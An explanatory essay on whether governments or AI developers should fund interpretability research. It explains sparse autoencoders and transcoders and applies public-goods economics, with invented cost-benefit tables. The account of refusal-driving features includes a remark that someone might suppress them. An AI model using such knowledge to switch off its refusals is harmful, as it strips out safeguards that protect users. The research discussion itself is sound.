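# Who should pay for AI interpretability research: governments or developers

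## What interpretability research produces and what makes a good public

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour, chiefly by examining its internal computations. It is needed because developers design a training process, which then sets billions of numbers that no engineer chose. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) observes that developers do not have to understand the mechanisms behind a model's abilities, and almost never do.

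The review also gives a fair idea of who does this work. Its contributors came from the AI companies Anthropic and Google DeepMind, universities such as MIT and Harvard, and small firms and non-profit groups. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, put it together on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. Several kinds of institution therefore already pay some of the cost. The debate over whether governments or developers should pay more uses terms from machine learning and public economics.

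### Looking inside a model

A model's internals are its weights, which are the numbers set during training, and its activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes, layer by layer, as it processes a particular text. Anyone with a chatbot account can see a model's outputs, but reading its internals requires the weights. Outsiders can therefore study the internals of an open-weight model, whose weights they can download, but can study those of a closed model only if the company gives them access.

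Having the numbers is not enough to understand them. A single neuron (one number among the activations) often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping directions in its activations.

The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is the best-known attempt to pull those directions apart. It is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features that people can try to label. Call the activations x. The SAE first computes a much longer list of features, f = σ(Ax + b), where A and b are numbers that training adjusts and σ is a function that sets weak values to zero. It then rebuilds the activations from the features as x̂ = Df + c. Training looks for the A, b, D and c that make this quantity small:

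‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in f)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. The language model does not change. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Alibaba trained SAEs of this type on the Qwen3 models. One of their settings for the smallest model has about 16,000 features, with a target of 80 (0.5 per cent) active at a time.

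In one of their experiments, the researchers took a request for help hacking into a computer and a reply that refused it, then passed the reply's activations through an SAE. Some features were often and strongly active on the words of the refusal. When the researchers intervened on features chosen this way, the model became more likely to refuse users' requests, which is decent evidence that the features help cause refusals rather than merely accompany them. The measure was crude, since it counted any reply containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal.

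Feature labels are human judgements. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the two usual ways to choose one: finding the inputs that activate the feature most, or changing the feature and observing what happens.

An SAE reconstructs the activations at one point in a model, so it doesn't show how the model gets from one set of activations to the next. A transcoder takes the input to one of the model's multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each position in the text separately, and predicts the layer's output, again using only a few features at a time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) showed why this helps in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. When transcoders replace the MLP layers, an earlier feature's direct contribution to a later one equals how active the earlier feature is on a given text, multiplied by a fixed number that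 depends only on the weights and is therefore the same for every text. In GPT-2 small, an old and tiny language model, they used the weights alone to find which word fragments most directly drive a certain feature. The top fragments were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature apparently detects European surnames, mostly Polish ones.

Transcoder features seem to be about as easy to interpret as SAE features. When Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 features of each type without knowing which was which, they found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the SAE's. The sample was small, and the researchers judged the features themselves. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a cleaner test on a model built so that the true components of each layer are available for comparison. On average, the transcoder's vectors matched the true ones 52.6% better than the SAE's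 did. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) recommends that researchers switch to transcoders, but notes as a drawback that a transcoder needs a particular component of the model to imitate, whereas researchers can train an SAE directly on the running total of activations that passes between layers.

A transcoder may predict a layer's output accurately without using the same mechanism as the layer, a caution that *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) credits to Chris Olah. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) provide some recent evidence for this concern in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They checked 13 openly available transcoders and found that in late layers, a substantial fraction of the active features were close copies of single neurons. The remaining features varied more from one training run to the next. Transcoders still did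 better at recovering fine-grained concepts, but the result is a reason to doubt that more of these tools would bring a proportionate gain in understanding.

In their review, Sharkey and colleagues list several goals for interpretability research: monitoring a model for signs of dangerous reasoning, editing its mechanisms, predicting what it will do in new situations, improving how developers train it, and extracting knowledge that the model has and people lack. Some of this is already possible on a small scale. In an illustration from Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a chatbot that normally says it has no personal preferences names plundering as its favourite activity when someone switches on its "pirate" features. Sharkey and colleagues say the field still has far to go on most of the serious goals.

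### Rivalry and excludability

Economists classify goods by whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others. Computing time is rival, because a chip that is running one team's experiment cannot run another's at the same time. A published explanation of how sparse autoencoders work is non-rival, because reading it leaves no less for anyone else. A good is excludable if its holder can keep other people from using it. The weights of a closed model are excludable, and the company that holds them withholds them from others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, Paul Samuelson put non-rivalry at the centre of the modern theory in 1954, and Richard Musgrave added excludability a few years later.

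A public good is non-rival, meaning one person can use it without leaving less for others, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can easily keep non-payers out. The discovery that neurons respond to unrelated things has been a public good since it was published. Private goods are both rival and excludable. Club goods are excludable but non-rival, so members can share them without using them up. SAEs are a club good if a company trains them on its closed model and lets only its own staff and a few invited partners use them.

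The economist James Buchanan, in Econlib's *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, accepted that strictly speaking no good or service fits the definition of a pure public good. Excludability in particular changes with law, technology and the owner's decisions. CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Market successes and failures*, part of a free online textbook, even classes open-source software as excludable, because people could be excluded from using it whether or not anyone is. On that reading, a downloadable SAE would be a club good even if nobody were excluded. But once other people have copies and a licence to share them, the developer cannot easily exclude non-payers, so the SAE is a public good for most purposes.

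A spillover is a benefit or harm from research that falls on someone other than whoever paid for it. For example, *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) traces circuits in Qwen-3 models with transcoders that two other researchers, Hanna and Ameisen, had trained and released. The paper's team did not have to repeat the training, and the transcoders remain available to others. Harm can spill over too, since someone who learns which features drive refusals might try to suppress them.

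All public goods have spillovers, but so do some goods that are not public. A company might use its private SAEs to find and fix a fault in its chatbot, which could make even people who have never paid the company safer. Spillovers also cross borders. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo from the think tank Federation of American Scientists, urges federal investment in interpretability partly to keep an American lead, but researchers in China could read any finding published with that money as easily as researchers in the United States.

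A good is underprovided when one more dollar spent on it would bring more than a dollar of total benefit. Suppose, with invented figures, that one more dollar spent on an open set of SAEs would bring 70 cents to the company that spends it and 60 cents to outsiders. The total benefit would be $1.30, but a company that counts only its own return would not spend the dollar. CORE Econ gives research and development as a standard case of underprovision, because other firms can exploit an innovation without having paid for it. Whether interpretability fits this pattern is an empirical question. If the company's own return on the extra dollar were $1.05, it would spend the dollar regardless of how much outsiders gained.

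### Which outputs are public

Interpretability research produces more than one good. The table below includes some of the research's inputs as well as its outputs, because a funder can pay for either.

| Good | Rival? | Excludable? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published findings | No | Hardly, after publication | Close to a public good |
| Trained SAEs and transcoders, if released | No | Hardly, once copies spread | Close to a public good |
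| Trained SAEs and transcoders, if kept in-house | No | Yes | Club good |
| Open software | No | Hardly, once copies spread | Close to a public good |
| Access to closed models | Partly: each user takes computing capacity and staff time | Yes | Club good, and nearly private when capacity is short |
| Compute | Yes | Yes | Private good |
| Trained researchers (their time) | Yes | Yes | Private good |
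| In-house know-how about one company's model | No | Yes, by choice, though departing staff carry some of it away | Club good with one member |

SAEs appear in two rows because their owner decides whether to release them openly. An open release is the publication of trained SAEs, similar artefacts or software that anyone may download and use. When He and colleagues at Alibaba published their paper in June 2026, the findings were available to everyone immediately, but the SAEs were not. A footnote promised the code and weights within months, and until the team uploaded them, it could keep everyone else from using them.

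The released SAEs also show that a tool can be expensive to produce even though each further download costs next to nothing. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), one of the papers that established the method, reports using orders of magnitude less compute than training the original models took. Covering every layer of a modern model takes much more. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which describes a release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, reports using over 20% of the compute that went into training GPT-3. The chips and staff hours behind such a release are private goods that the developer had to take from some other use.

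Researchers' time is private in the same sense, because a researcher who spends a year at one laboratory cannot spend it at another. Their training is harder to classify, because the university or company that provides it cannot stop the people it trains from taking their skills elsewhere, so part of the benefit goes to the next employer.

In-house know-how comes closest to the economist Paul Romer's description of technology in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1989) as a "nonrival, partially excludable good", neither a conventional good nor a public one. Others could use a company's knowledge of which features in its own model matter, and which methods failed on it, without depleting that knowledge, but the company keeps it secret. Publishing it would not always make it useful. Lieberum and colleagues note that SAE research on proprietary models is harder for the wider community to build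 on, so a finding can be public while the model needed to test it remains closed.

Buchanan held that the classification of goods cannot determine which ones a society should organise collectively, so the last column should not be read as a list of who should pay for what. Part of the difficulty is that the funder can change the classification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a suggestion that some goods are public because governments provide them, not the other way round. Similarly, a set of SAEs would become a public good under a grant that requires open release, but not under a commercial contract that requires secrecy.

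Interpretability research is therefore only partly a public good. Published findings and openly released tools fit the definition well, but compute, researchers' time and whatever a company keeps private do not. One side of the dispute holds that the market supplies too little of the public part, so governments should fund it. The other holds that frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, already pay for interpretability because it serves their business.

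## Why the market might supply too little interpretability research

The economic case for public funding is decades older than interpretability research. Richard Nelson's *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) argued that companies pay for less basic research than society needs, and Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) made the argument in a more general form. People who want governments to fund interpretability mostly rely on this reasoning, sometimes without naming it. They can add two arguments that are more specific to AI. Developers do not bear the full cost of an accident, and a developer that reports on its own model is also selling that model.

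### Why companies underinvest in basic research

Nelson defined the social value of research as the discounted stream of benefits it brings to everyone. Society should keep paying for research as long as that value exceeds what the same resources would produce elsewhere. A company makes a similar calculation but counts only the benefits it can turn into revenue.

The two calculations can agree fairly well for applied research, where a company wants a particular product and can sell it. Basic research has looser goals, and its useful results are often ones nobody was looking for. Nelson gave the example of Louis Pasteur, who accidentally inoculated some chickens with a weak strain of cholera. They fell ill and recovered. Not wanting to waste them, he later gave them a fresh culture that should have killed them, and when they stayed healthy, he began researching why. A poultry company that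 had paid for the experiment would have captured very little of what medicine gained from that research.

Nelson thought that a company with many kinds of product would do more basic research than a narrow one, because it would be more likely to have a use for an unexpected result. He also thought a monopolist might be well placed to pay for such research, since it could hold on to a finding until it became useful. Arrow took nearly the opposite view of monopoly, because a monopolist already earns a profit before it invents anything. An invention is worth only the increase in that profit to the monopolist, whereas an outside inventor who licenses to a competitive industry can earn more from the same idea. Frontier AI has a few large companies competing hard, so neither model fits it well.

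Arrow gave three reasons to expect too little research of any kind, one of which is risk. Nobody can predict what a research project will find, and insurance against failure would weaken the researchers' motive to succeed. A large corporation with many small projects can absorb failures, but he considered this an imperfect solution. Interpretability research is risky in this sense because a company may spend a year on a method that turns out to explain little.

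Another reason is that inventors cannot collect most of what their inventions are worth. He gave the example of elaborate tests showing that some metal resists high heat. Everyone who uses the metal for that property benefits from the tests. So do a second inventor who gets the idea of testing chemically related metals and anyone who benefits from what that inventor finds. No workable patent law could determine what all these people owe the first inventor. Benefits spread in a similar way in interpretability research. The finding that single neurons respond to unrelated things gave researchers a reason to develop sparse autoencoders, but people who now use them owe no payment to the researchers who made that finding.

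His remaining reason is that knowledge has increasing returns in use, because discovering it costs the same whether one company uses it or a thousand do. Any price above the cost of passing it on therefore excludes someone who could have used it.

Arrow expected the shortage to be worst for basic research, because it is used mainly as an input to other research, where its value is hardest to predict and charge for. Interpretability research ranges from applied to basic. A tool that helps engineers find a fault in a chatbot is close to a product, so the theory gives little reason to expect a shortage of such tools. A study of how networks store concepts in general may have no users except other researchers. The argument for public money is much stronger for basic studies like this, though people who make the argument seldom distinguish them from applied work.

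Nelson later came to think that he had drawn the line between basic and applied research too sharply. In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”* (2006), he credits his study of the transistor with changing his mind. William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories, a corporate laboratory, built an amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted. Shockley realized that the physics was incomplete, and his work to fix it led to a Nobel Prize. Much of what people call basic research starts from a practical puzzle of this sort. Donald Stokes used the term "Pasteur's Quadrant" for fields in which researchers seek both deep understanding and the solution to a practical problem. Interpretability fits this description well, so the fact that it is fundamental research does not mean that no company will pay for it.

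Nelson also became dissatisfied with the idea of market failure, which he and Arrow had both relied on. He argued that explaining universities as a response to markets that work badly reveals very little about what universities do well. He still held, as he had originally, that basic findings should stay open, because progress in a field depends on many people trying competing ideas, and an owner who controls the underlying science can decide who gets to try.

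### How much research would be enough

Saying that companies buy too little implies some idea of the right amount. Paul Samuelson supplied one in 1954, in a paper that, as Pickhardt (2006) notes in *Fifty Years after Samuelson's “The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure”*, took up only two and a half pages. Claremont McKenna College's *Public good* gives the condition in its textbook form: provision is optimal where the sum of individual marginal rates of substitution equals the social marginal cost. A person's marginal rate of substitution is how much of other goods they would give up for a little more of this one. If everyone measures that sacrifice in money, the condition for n people or organisations becomes:

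MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Here MB is the benefit each of them gets from one more unit, and MC is what that unit costs. The good is non-rival, so everyone uses the same unit and the condition adds their benefits together.

An example with invented numbers shows how far a market could fall short of this condition. Four developers and the public can all use any interpretability research that someone pays for. Each unit of research costs $10 million, and later units are worth less than earlier ones. The q-th unit is worth $40 million/q to the largest developer, $20 million/q to each of the other three, and $60 million/q to the public, for a total of $160 million/q.

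| Unit | Largest developer | Three other developers together | Public | Total benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $40M | $60M | $60M | $160M | $10M |
| 4th | $10M | $15M | $15M | $40M | $10M |
| 5th | $8M | $12M | $12M | $32M | $10M |
| 10th | $4M | $6M | $6M | $16M | $10M |
| 16th | $2.5M | $3.75M | $3.75M | $10M | $10M |

The largest developer buys four units and stops, because a fifth would cost it $10 million and bring it only $8 million. Each of the other developers would buy two units if it were alone. With four available for free, a fifth is worth only $4 million to each of them, so they buy none. The efficient amount is 16 units, where the total benefit of the last unit equals its cost. The 12 missing units would cost $120 million and produce about $208 million in benefits.

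Nelson suggested that an industry could reduce this kind of shortage by setting up a cooperative laboratory. If the four developers in the example pooled their money and counted one another's benefits, they would buy ten units. That would close half the gap without public spending. The remaining six units are worth buying only to someone who also counts the public's benefit.

Nelson argued that private spending on basic research is a sign that too little is being done, which is nearly the opposite of the common reply that the market must be working because developers already fund interpretability. Suppose that a laboratory keeps doing basic research until the next project would only just pay for itself. If other people would benefit from that project too, its total benefit exceeds its cost, and society should want more research than the laboratory will do. The fourth unit in the example is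 such a project, because the largest developer only breaks even on it while everyone else gains $30 million. Nelson admitted that the proof is not conclusive, because it assumes that it makes no difference whether a company or a public laboratory does the work. It also leaves open whether a company would cut its own spending once a government began to pay.

The numbers also depend on the assumption that each unit is worth less than the one before. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) describes a school of growth theory in which returns to research can rise as knowledge accumulates, because inventors combine existing ideas and each new idea greatly increases the number of possible combinations. If interpretability worked like this, the efficient amount could be far above 16 units. The efficient amount could instead be close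 to what developers buy now if most of the easy findings had already been made, or if outsiders could do little with further ones.

Nobody can directly observe how much developers value shared interpretability research. Samuelson pointed out that people have a selfish reason to hide how much they value a public good. If a government charged developers in proportion to what they gained from shared research, each developer would benefit from understating its gain. If the government instead subsidized whatever research developers called valuable, they might well exaggerate its value.

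### Open results and secret results

The example assumed that everyone could use the research, but a developer could keep its results secret. This leads to the central dilemma in Arrow's paper. Existing information is non-rival, so it should be free apart from the cost of passing it on. If it is free, however, nobody can earn back what it cost to produce. A company has more reason to do research if it can keep the results secret or charge for them, but society then gets less use out of what it finds.

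Selling the information does not resolve the dilemma. A buyer cannot tell what a finding is worth until they know what it is, and by then they have it without paying. The first buyer can also pass it on cheaply, which destroys the seller's monopoly. Legal protection helps a little, but using information tends to reveal it, and staff who change employers take it with them.

Suppose, in the example with invented numbers, that each developer keeps its research secret and the public gets no benefit from it. The largest developer still buys four units. The three others can no longer use its results, so each buys two units of its own.

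| Arrangement | Units bought | Cost | Total benefit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open results, developers pay separately | 4 | $40M | $333M | $293M |
| Secret results, developers pay separately | 10, many of them duplicates | $100M | $173M | $73M |
| Open results, efficient amount | 16 | $160M | $541M | $381M |

Secrecy raises spending from $40 million to $100 million and reduces the net benefit by three quarters. In reality the reduction would be smaller, because customers gain something when a developer uses private research to improve its product. Even so, companies' spending on interpretability is a poor measure of how well the market supplies it, because high spending could result from companies repeating one another's work.

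A funder can avoid the dilemma by paying for research up front and letting everyone use the results. Arrow concluded that an optimal amount of research would require money from "the government or some other agency not governed by profit-and-loss criteria". Philanthropic funders fit the second description, and he mentioned private philanthropy and industry as possible backers of research institutes.

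One argument for government funding is that governments can recover some of the benefit. *R&D is a huge externality, so why do markets do so much*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a government taxes the whole economy, so it gains when new knowledge helps companies other than the one that produced it. It cannot tax gains in other countries, which weakens the incentive more for small countries than for the United States. The post also questions the standard argument that markets do too little research and development, since they do a great deal of it.

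Public money has kept research tools open before. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, cites the Human Genome Project, which helped prevent companies from broadly patenting gene sequences by putting them in the public domain. Publicly funded SAEs could similarly keep tools for studying AI models open. Open research need not compete with companies' applied work. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a National Academies report on government support for computing research, emphasises how exploratory research can guide and complement that work.

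Arrow was less confident about how a government should decide how much to spend on research. It would have to compare the expected social benefit of research with that of other spending, and he thought it could at best extrapolate from past returns, which are very difficult to calculate. He also cited a colleague's view that governments are biased against risky projects. Risk is one of the reasons companies are supposed to underinvest, so if officials also avoid risky research, moving the decision to them will not fix that part of the problem.

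### Accidents that developers do not fully pay for

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI accident would do $50 billion of harm, of which the developer would bear $5 billion through lawsuits and lost customers. A $10 million interpretability project that reduced the chance of the accident by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $50 million to society but only $5 million to the developer, so the developer would turn it down.

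On this argument, a developer undervalues interpretability research because the developer does not count harm to other people. The developer would undervalue the research even if it concerned a fault in one closed model and were useless to every other company. Patents and secrecy, which prevent copying, therefore could not correct the problem.

The Institute for Progress comes closest to making this case. In its introduction to *The Launch Sequence*, published in August 2025, it warns that private incentives to prevent misuse could be "dwarfed by the scale of the risks" that AI imposes on the public. It limits this warning to "the worst case" and grants that leading laboratories have some incentives to prevent misuse. The warning is about misuse in general, so applying it to interpretability requires assuming that understanding a model's internals makes serious harm less likely. That is plausible,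 but nobody has established the quantity that the example sets at a tenth of a percentage point.

Even if the claim is right, the government could respond with stricter liability instead of a research grant. A law that made the developer pay for all $50 billion of harm would make the project worth $50 million to the developer, which would then fund it. Liability has limits, since a company cannot pay out more than it owns and courts may struggle to trace the cause of an accident. The case for public funding of prevention is therefore stronger when the harm is larger and harder to trace. For smaller accidents, the argument supports stricter liability at least as much as public research.

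### Findings from someone other than the seller

Regulators and customers may need an explanation of a model from someone other than the company selling it. In *Who Gets to Study AI (And Why That Matters)*, Haley Moller notes that a page on which Anthropic presented research into "emotion concepts" in its Claude model had a button at the top inviting readers to try Claude. She worries about emphasis and framing, because the people with the deepest access to a model are often those with the strongest reason to show that it can be understood and governed. She does not accuse the company of faking anything, and she allows that the research may be scientifically meaningful.

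Moller suggests reading a corporate interpretability paper as two arguments. The first is empirical, for example that a certain internal feature causes a certain behaviour. The second is that the company can therefore understand and control its product. A reader could accept the first and still doubt the second. The distinction is useful because independent researchers with access to the model can often check the empirical argument, while the argument about control depends heavily on what the company chose to study and publish.

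However much a developer spends, independence is a reason to want more than one source of research. The numerical example treats all units of research as interchangeable, but if a regulator needs an outside check on the largest developer's model, sixteen units of that developer's own research may not provide it. Nelson admitted the same weakness in his argument about private laboratories. Here it favours public funding, because it matters who does the research.

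The outside researcher does not have to work for a government. Moller does not call for public money, and she responded by starting a publication with subscribers. Customers could pay for independent tests, as they pay for other kinds of advice. But a published test helps every customer, including those who did not contribute, so the free-rider problem returns. Specialist firms have a different problem. Moller argues that interpretability companies such as Goodfire are also selling the idea that experts can make models understandable.

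Governments have interests of their own too. The Federation of American Scientists memo presents interpretability largely as a way to get AI adopted for military, intelligence and other high-stakes uses. An agency that has already decided to buy a system might welcome reassuring research about it as much as the seller would. Public funding would protect better if the funder had no stake in whether the system was used.

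### What the advocates assert and what they measure

The Federation of American Scientists memo, by a policy fellow, makes the most direct request for federal money. It recommends that the US government name interpretability a "strategic priority" in its national AI research plan, so that agencies would ask Congress to fund it. It proposes grants and prizes, tax credits for companies that do interpretability research or adopt interpretable systems, and promises to buy interpretability platforms. The memo also recommends research agreements with companies and a preference for interpretable AI in government purchasing. Several of these measures would send public money to developers, so a larger public budget would not necessarily mean more independent research.

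The memo contains only one sentence on why the market might supply too little interpretability research. According to that sentence, the national plan is meant for high-risk research that industry is unlikely to take on because it may not bring "immediate commercial returns". This description of the plan's purpose comes from a government request for information, and the memo does not show that interpretability research fits this description. Elsewhere, the memo credits the leading AI companies with progress on interpretability and quotes researchers from one of them who want "significant investment" in basic science.

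Most of the memo's case is about speed. The author cites an estimate that it could take 5 to 10 years to reliably understand model internals, and a forecast that AI with human-level general abilities could arrive as early as 2027. Such a gap would be a good reason to want faster progress, but it isn't evidence that the market supplies too little research. Interpretability could lag because it is very difficult, in which case another dollar might achieve little even if society valued success highly. It could also lag because developers ignore most of the benefit. Only the second explanation is a market failure, and the two estimates are consistent with both.

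The Institute for Progress's *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of proposals for AI projects in science and security, refers more broadly to risks from AI that "industry isn’t sufficiently incentivized to solve". It selects projects that commercial incentives are unlikely to produce. Kathleen Fisher, listed there as director of an office at the US defence research agency DARPA, gives her opinion that work on safe and trustworthy guardrails for AI models must go "much faster than it has been".

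In its introduction to the collection, the Institute for Progress states that markets tend to undersupply public goods. Its examples are AI tools for checking scientific studies, medical treatments that nobody can patent, and basic neuroscience. The argument extends naturally to interpretability, though the institute does not make that connection there.

The introduction also states that technical research on AI misuse and misalignment makes up around 2 per cent of published AI papers and receives roughly $100 million a year. These figures cover AI safety as a whole, of which interpretability is a part. More importantly, neither figure measures the total benefit of spending another dollar, which determines whether there is too little research.

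The Institute for Progress also acknowledges weaknesses in public research. It reports that American researchers can wait up to 20 months for a grant and that lead researchers spend almost half their time on grant paperwork. AI models change every few months, so a proposal could be obsolete before the money arrives. Even if the market supplies too little interpretability research, a government might struggle to do better.

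Measuring underprovision would require estimating how much outsiders gain from additional interpretability research at the current level of spending. The theory gives good reason to expect some gain, especially from basic work, but it doesn't show whether the missing research would cost $10 million a year or $10 billion. The Federation of American Scientists memo acknowledges that the government may first need a clearer idea of which frontier developers already do enough interpretability research.

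## Why developers pay for interpretability research themselves

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all funded interpretability research themselves. People who think developers should pay for this research take this as a sign that it serves the companies' business, so governments can leave it to them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes public funding of science in general, holds that successful companies in rich countries "ensure that their research needs are met". But a company's research needs are narrower than society's, and its competitors can read whatever it publishes. A good defence of developer funding has to explain why a company would pay for research it cannot keep to itself.

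### One buyer can be enough

The economist Mancur Olson explained why groups often fail to get things that all their members want. A farmer who pays dues to a lobby for a tariff gets the same higher crop price as a neighbour who pays nothing, so each has a reason to let others pay. But according to the student notes in Wikisum's *Olson*, his book *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) also described "privileged groups", whose members would gain more from a public good than providing it alone would cost them. Such a group gets at least some of the good, even if most members pay nothing.

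The four developers in the previous section's invented example are a privileged group because the first unit of research costs $10 million and is worth $40 million to the largest developer, which buys it regardless of who else benefits. The public is more like the farmers. It values the same unit at $60 million, but if 60 million people share that benefit, each gains a dollar, which is too little for any of them to commission the research.

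This explains why some research happens, but not why there would be enough. A pool of all four developers would buy ten of the efficient 16 units, including six of the 12 that would be missing without it. Those six would provide about $75 million of the $88 million or so in net benefit available from all 12, because they are more valuable than the six still missing. A government that bought the last six would add only about $12 million in net benefit, before the cost of running a grant programme.

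Pools like this exist. Seven American regional telephone companies founded a joint laboratory, Bell Communications Research, in 1984. But pools are hard to form even when every member would gain. Suppose the largest developer keeps paying for the first four units, and all four developers share the $60 million cost of the next six in proportion to what they gain. Each smaller developer would pay $12 million and gain about $17 million, for a net gain of about $5 million. If one of them stayed out, the other three developers would still buy eight units, and the one outside would get four extra units for free, worth almost $13 million to it. Each smaller developer therefore has a reason to stay out and let the others pay. The pool could deter this by sharing its results only with members, but the research would then be a club good, and the public would lose its share of the benefit.

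### Research as a way to learn

Olson's argument counts only the value of the findings. In 1990 Nathan Rosenberg, an economist who studied the history of technology, asked why companies do basic research with their own money. Several of his answers, summarised in AcaWiki's *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, concern other benefits of doing it. Basic research is a very long-term investment, which suits established companies that can plan far ahead and some venture-backed companies that hope for a very large payoff. Sometimes staff working on an applied problem discover something basic by accident. Where a government is the only buyer, a company can use research to show its competence. Taking part in a research community may also be the best way for a company to keep up with it.

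Much of this fits frontier AI. Evidence that developers understand their models might impress a cautious customer, although Moller's warning about companies that study their own products applies to that evidence too. Developers also take part in the research community. Potts wrote *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) for a meeting of academic and industry researchers that Anthropic organised with Goodfire, an interpretability company. A developer without its own interpretability researchers would probably have learned less from such a meeting.

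Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, built a theory of research spending on the assumption that companies do research partly to learn from competitors and from university and government laboratories. Economists call the ability to learn from others in this way absorptive capacity. Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* (2015), state the implication strongly, saying that a company can exploit its competitors' discoveries only by doing its own research. If so, open publication gives a company a reason to spend more on research, because its researchers have more to learn from.

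Suppose that each developer in the example needed to do two units of its own research before it could use anyone else's. The smaller developers could no longer just wait for the largest one's results. Each of the four would fund two units, for a total of eight. That is twice the total in the original example but half the efficient amount.

Cohen and Levinthal showed that spillovers may lead an industry to do more research than it would if companies could not learn from one another. Aghion and Jaravel caution that this extra research would not by itself close the gap between what companies spend and what would be best for society.

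Companies can also lose interest in research. American corporate research was already declining when Rosenberg was explaining it. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018), in *A theory of the US innovation ecosystem*, report that basic and applied research fell from 28 per cent of corporate R&D in the United States in 1985 to less than 20 per cent in 2015, with development making up the rest. They suggest that large companies withdrew partly because they could draw on so much useful research from universities and start-ups.

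In Arora and colleagues' model, large companies can do either too much or too little research in-house. They may do too much because they would have to share the profits from working with a start-up. They may do too little because they can profit from a start-up's invention even when several others like it are available and society needs only one. Arora and colleagues think the United States has probably moved from too much in-house research to too little since about 1990. Developers that now pay for their own interpretability research could likewise cut back if outsiders began to supply good tools, and whether that mattered would depend on who was paying the outsiders.

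### When a spillover leaves no gap

The case for public funding usually starts from the fact that outsiders benefit from research they did not pay for. Buchanan and Stubblebine (1962) give the best theoretical reply in *Externality*, which examines when a spillover gives anyone a reason to change what is happening. They called a spillover Pareto-relevant if the people affected could pay for a change and leave everyone at least as well off. Outsiders may therefore benefit greatly from something and still have no reason to pay for more of it.

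Knowledge Problem, an economics newsletter, illustrates this with a keen gardener whose flowers delight the neighbourhood. If a grateful neighbour gives the gardener $20 and the gardener plants more flowers in response, the spillover was Pareto-relevant. If the gardener has already planted as many as anyone could want, the $20 doesn't change the garden. The neighbours enjoy the flowers in both cases, so their enjoyment alone doesn't show that a subsidy would do any good.

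To apply the test to research, let B be the value of the next unit to the developer, E its value to everyone else, and C its cost. The market leaves out a unit that society should want when:

B < C < B + E

In the original example, the largest developer would lose $2 million on the fifth unit, even though everyone else would gain $24 million from it.

If useful projects instead run out after four units, a fifth would be worth nothing to anyone. Outsiders still get $250 million of benefit from the first four without paying for them, but there is no underprovision because the developer already funds every useful unit. A grant for a fifth unit would waste $10 million, and a grant for the first four would pay the developer for work it was going to do anyway.

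| Variant of the example | Units bought | Efficient amount | Net benefit missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers pay separately and share results | 4 | 16 | $88M |
| Each developer needs two units of its own to use others' results | 8 | 16 | $26M |
| Developers pool their money | 10 | 16 | $12M |
| Useful projects run out after four units | 4 | 4 | $0 |

This is also a reply to Nelson's claim that private spending on basic research is a sign of too little research. A laboratory might stop spending because it has run out of good ideas. The reply works only if the benefits to outsiders also run out or are very small. If a developer can adjust its budget a dollar at a time, it will stop where the next dollar would not quite pay for itself, and even a modest benefit to others would then make more research worthwhile overall.

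Interpretability still seems to have projects left to do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that his company had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized commercial model, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. Researchers had traced only a small number of the circuits that connect features, and he expected there to be millions. Potts wrote in August 2025 that the number of success stories was "rising fast". Both men work in the field and have reasons to be optimistic about it, and not every unlabelled concept would make a useful project. Many transcoder features closely resemble single neurons, which suggests that returns to some tools may already be falling. Even so, the case with no gap at all seems unlikely for the field as a whole, though it could be right for particular methods.

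### What developers have got for their money

In theory, developers have several possible reasons to pay for interpretability research. Determining whether it pays off commercially requires looking at how they have used it.

Amodei's essay is the clearest statement that a developer hopes to make money from interpretability. He wrote that Anthropic would try to use it to create a "unique advantage", especially in industries where customers particularly value explanations, and he told competitors who disliked the idea to invest more themselves. One of his examples was mortgage assessment, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions, so they can't use models that nobody can explain. The reasoning is sensible, but Amodei described only an intention and reported no sales. A lender's regulator also might not accept a list of internal features as an explanation for refusing a loan.

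A developer that wants a unique advantage also has a reason to keep its best methods secret, because the advantage is unique only while competitors lack it. In the earlier example, secrecy made developers spend more while society gained less.

Amodei asked governments to make developers disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models, and to restrict chip exports to China so that democracies would have more time. He did not ask them to fund interpretability research. The company he heads was already paying for this research, and he urged other companies to put more resources into it. He also said that the field needed many more academic and independent researchers.

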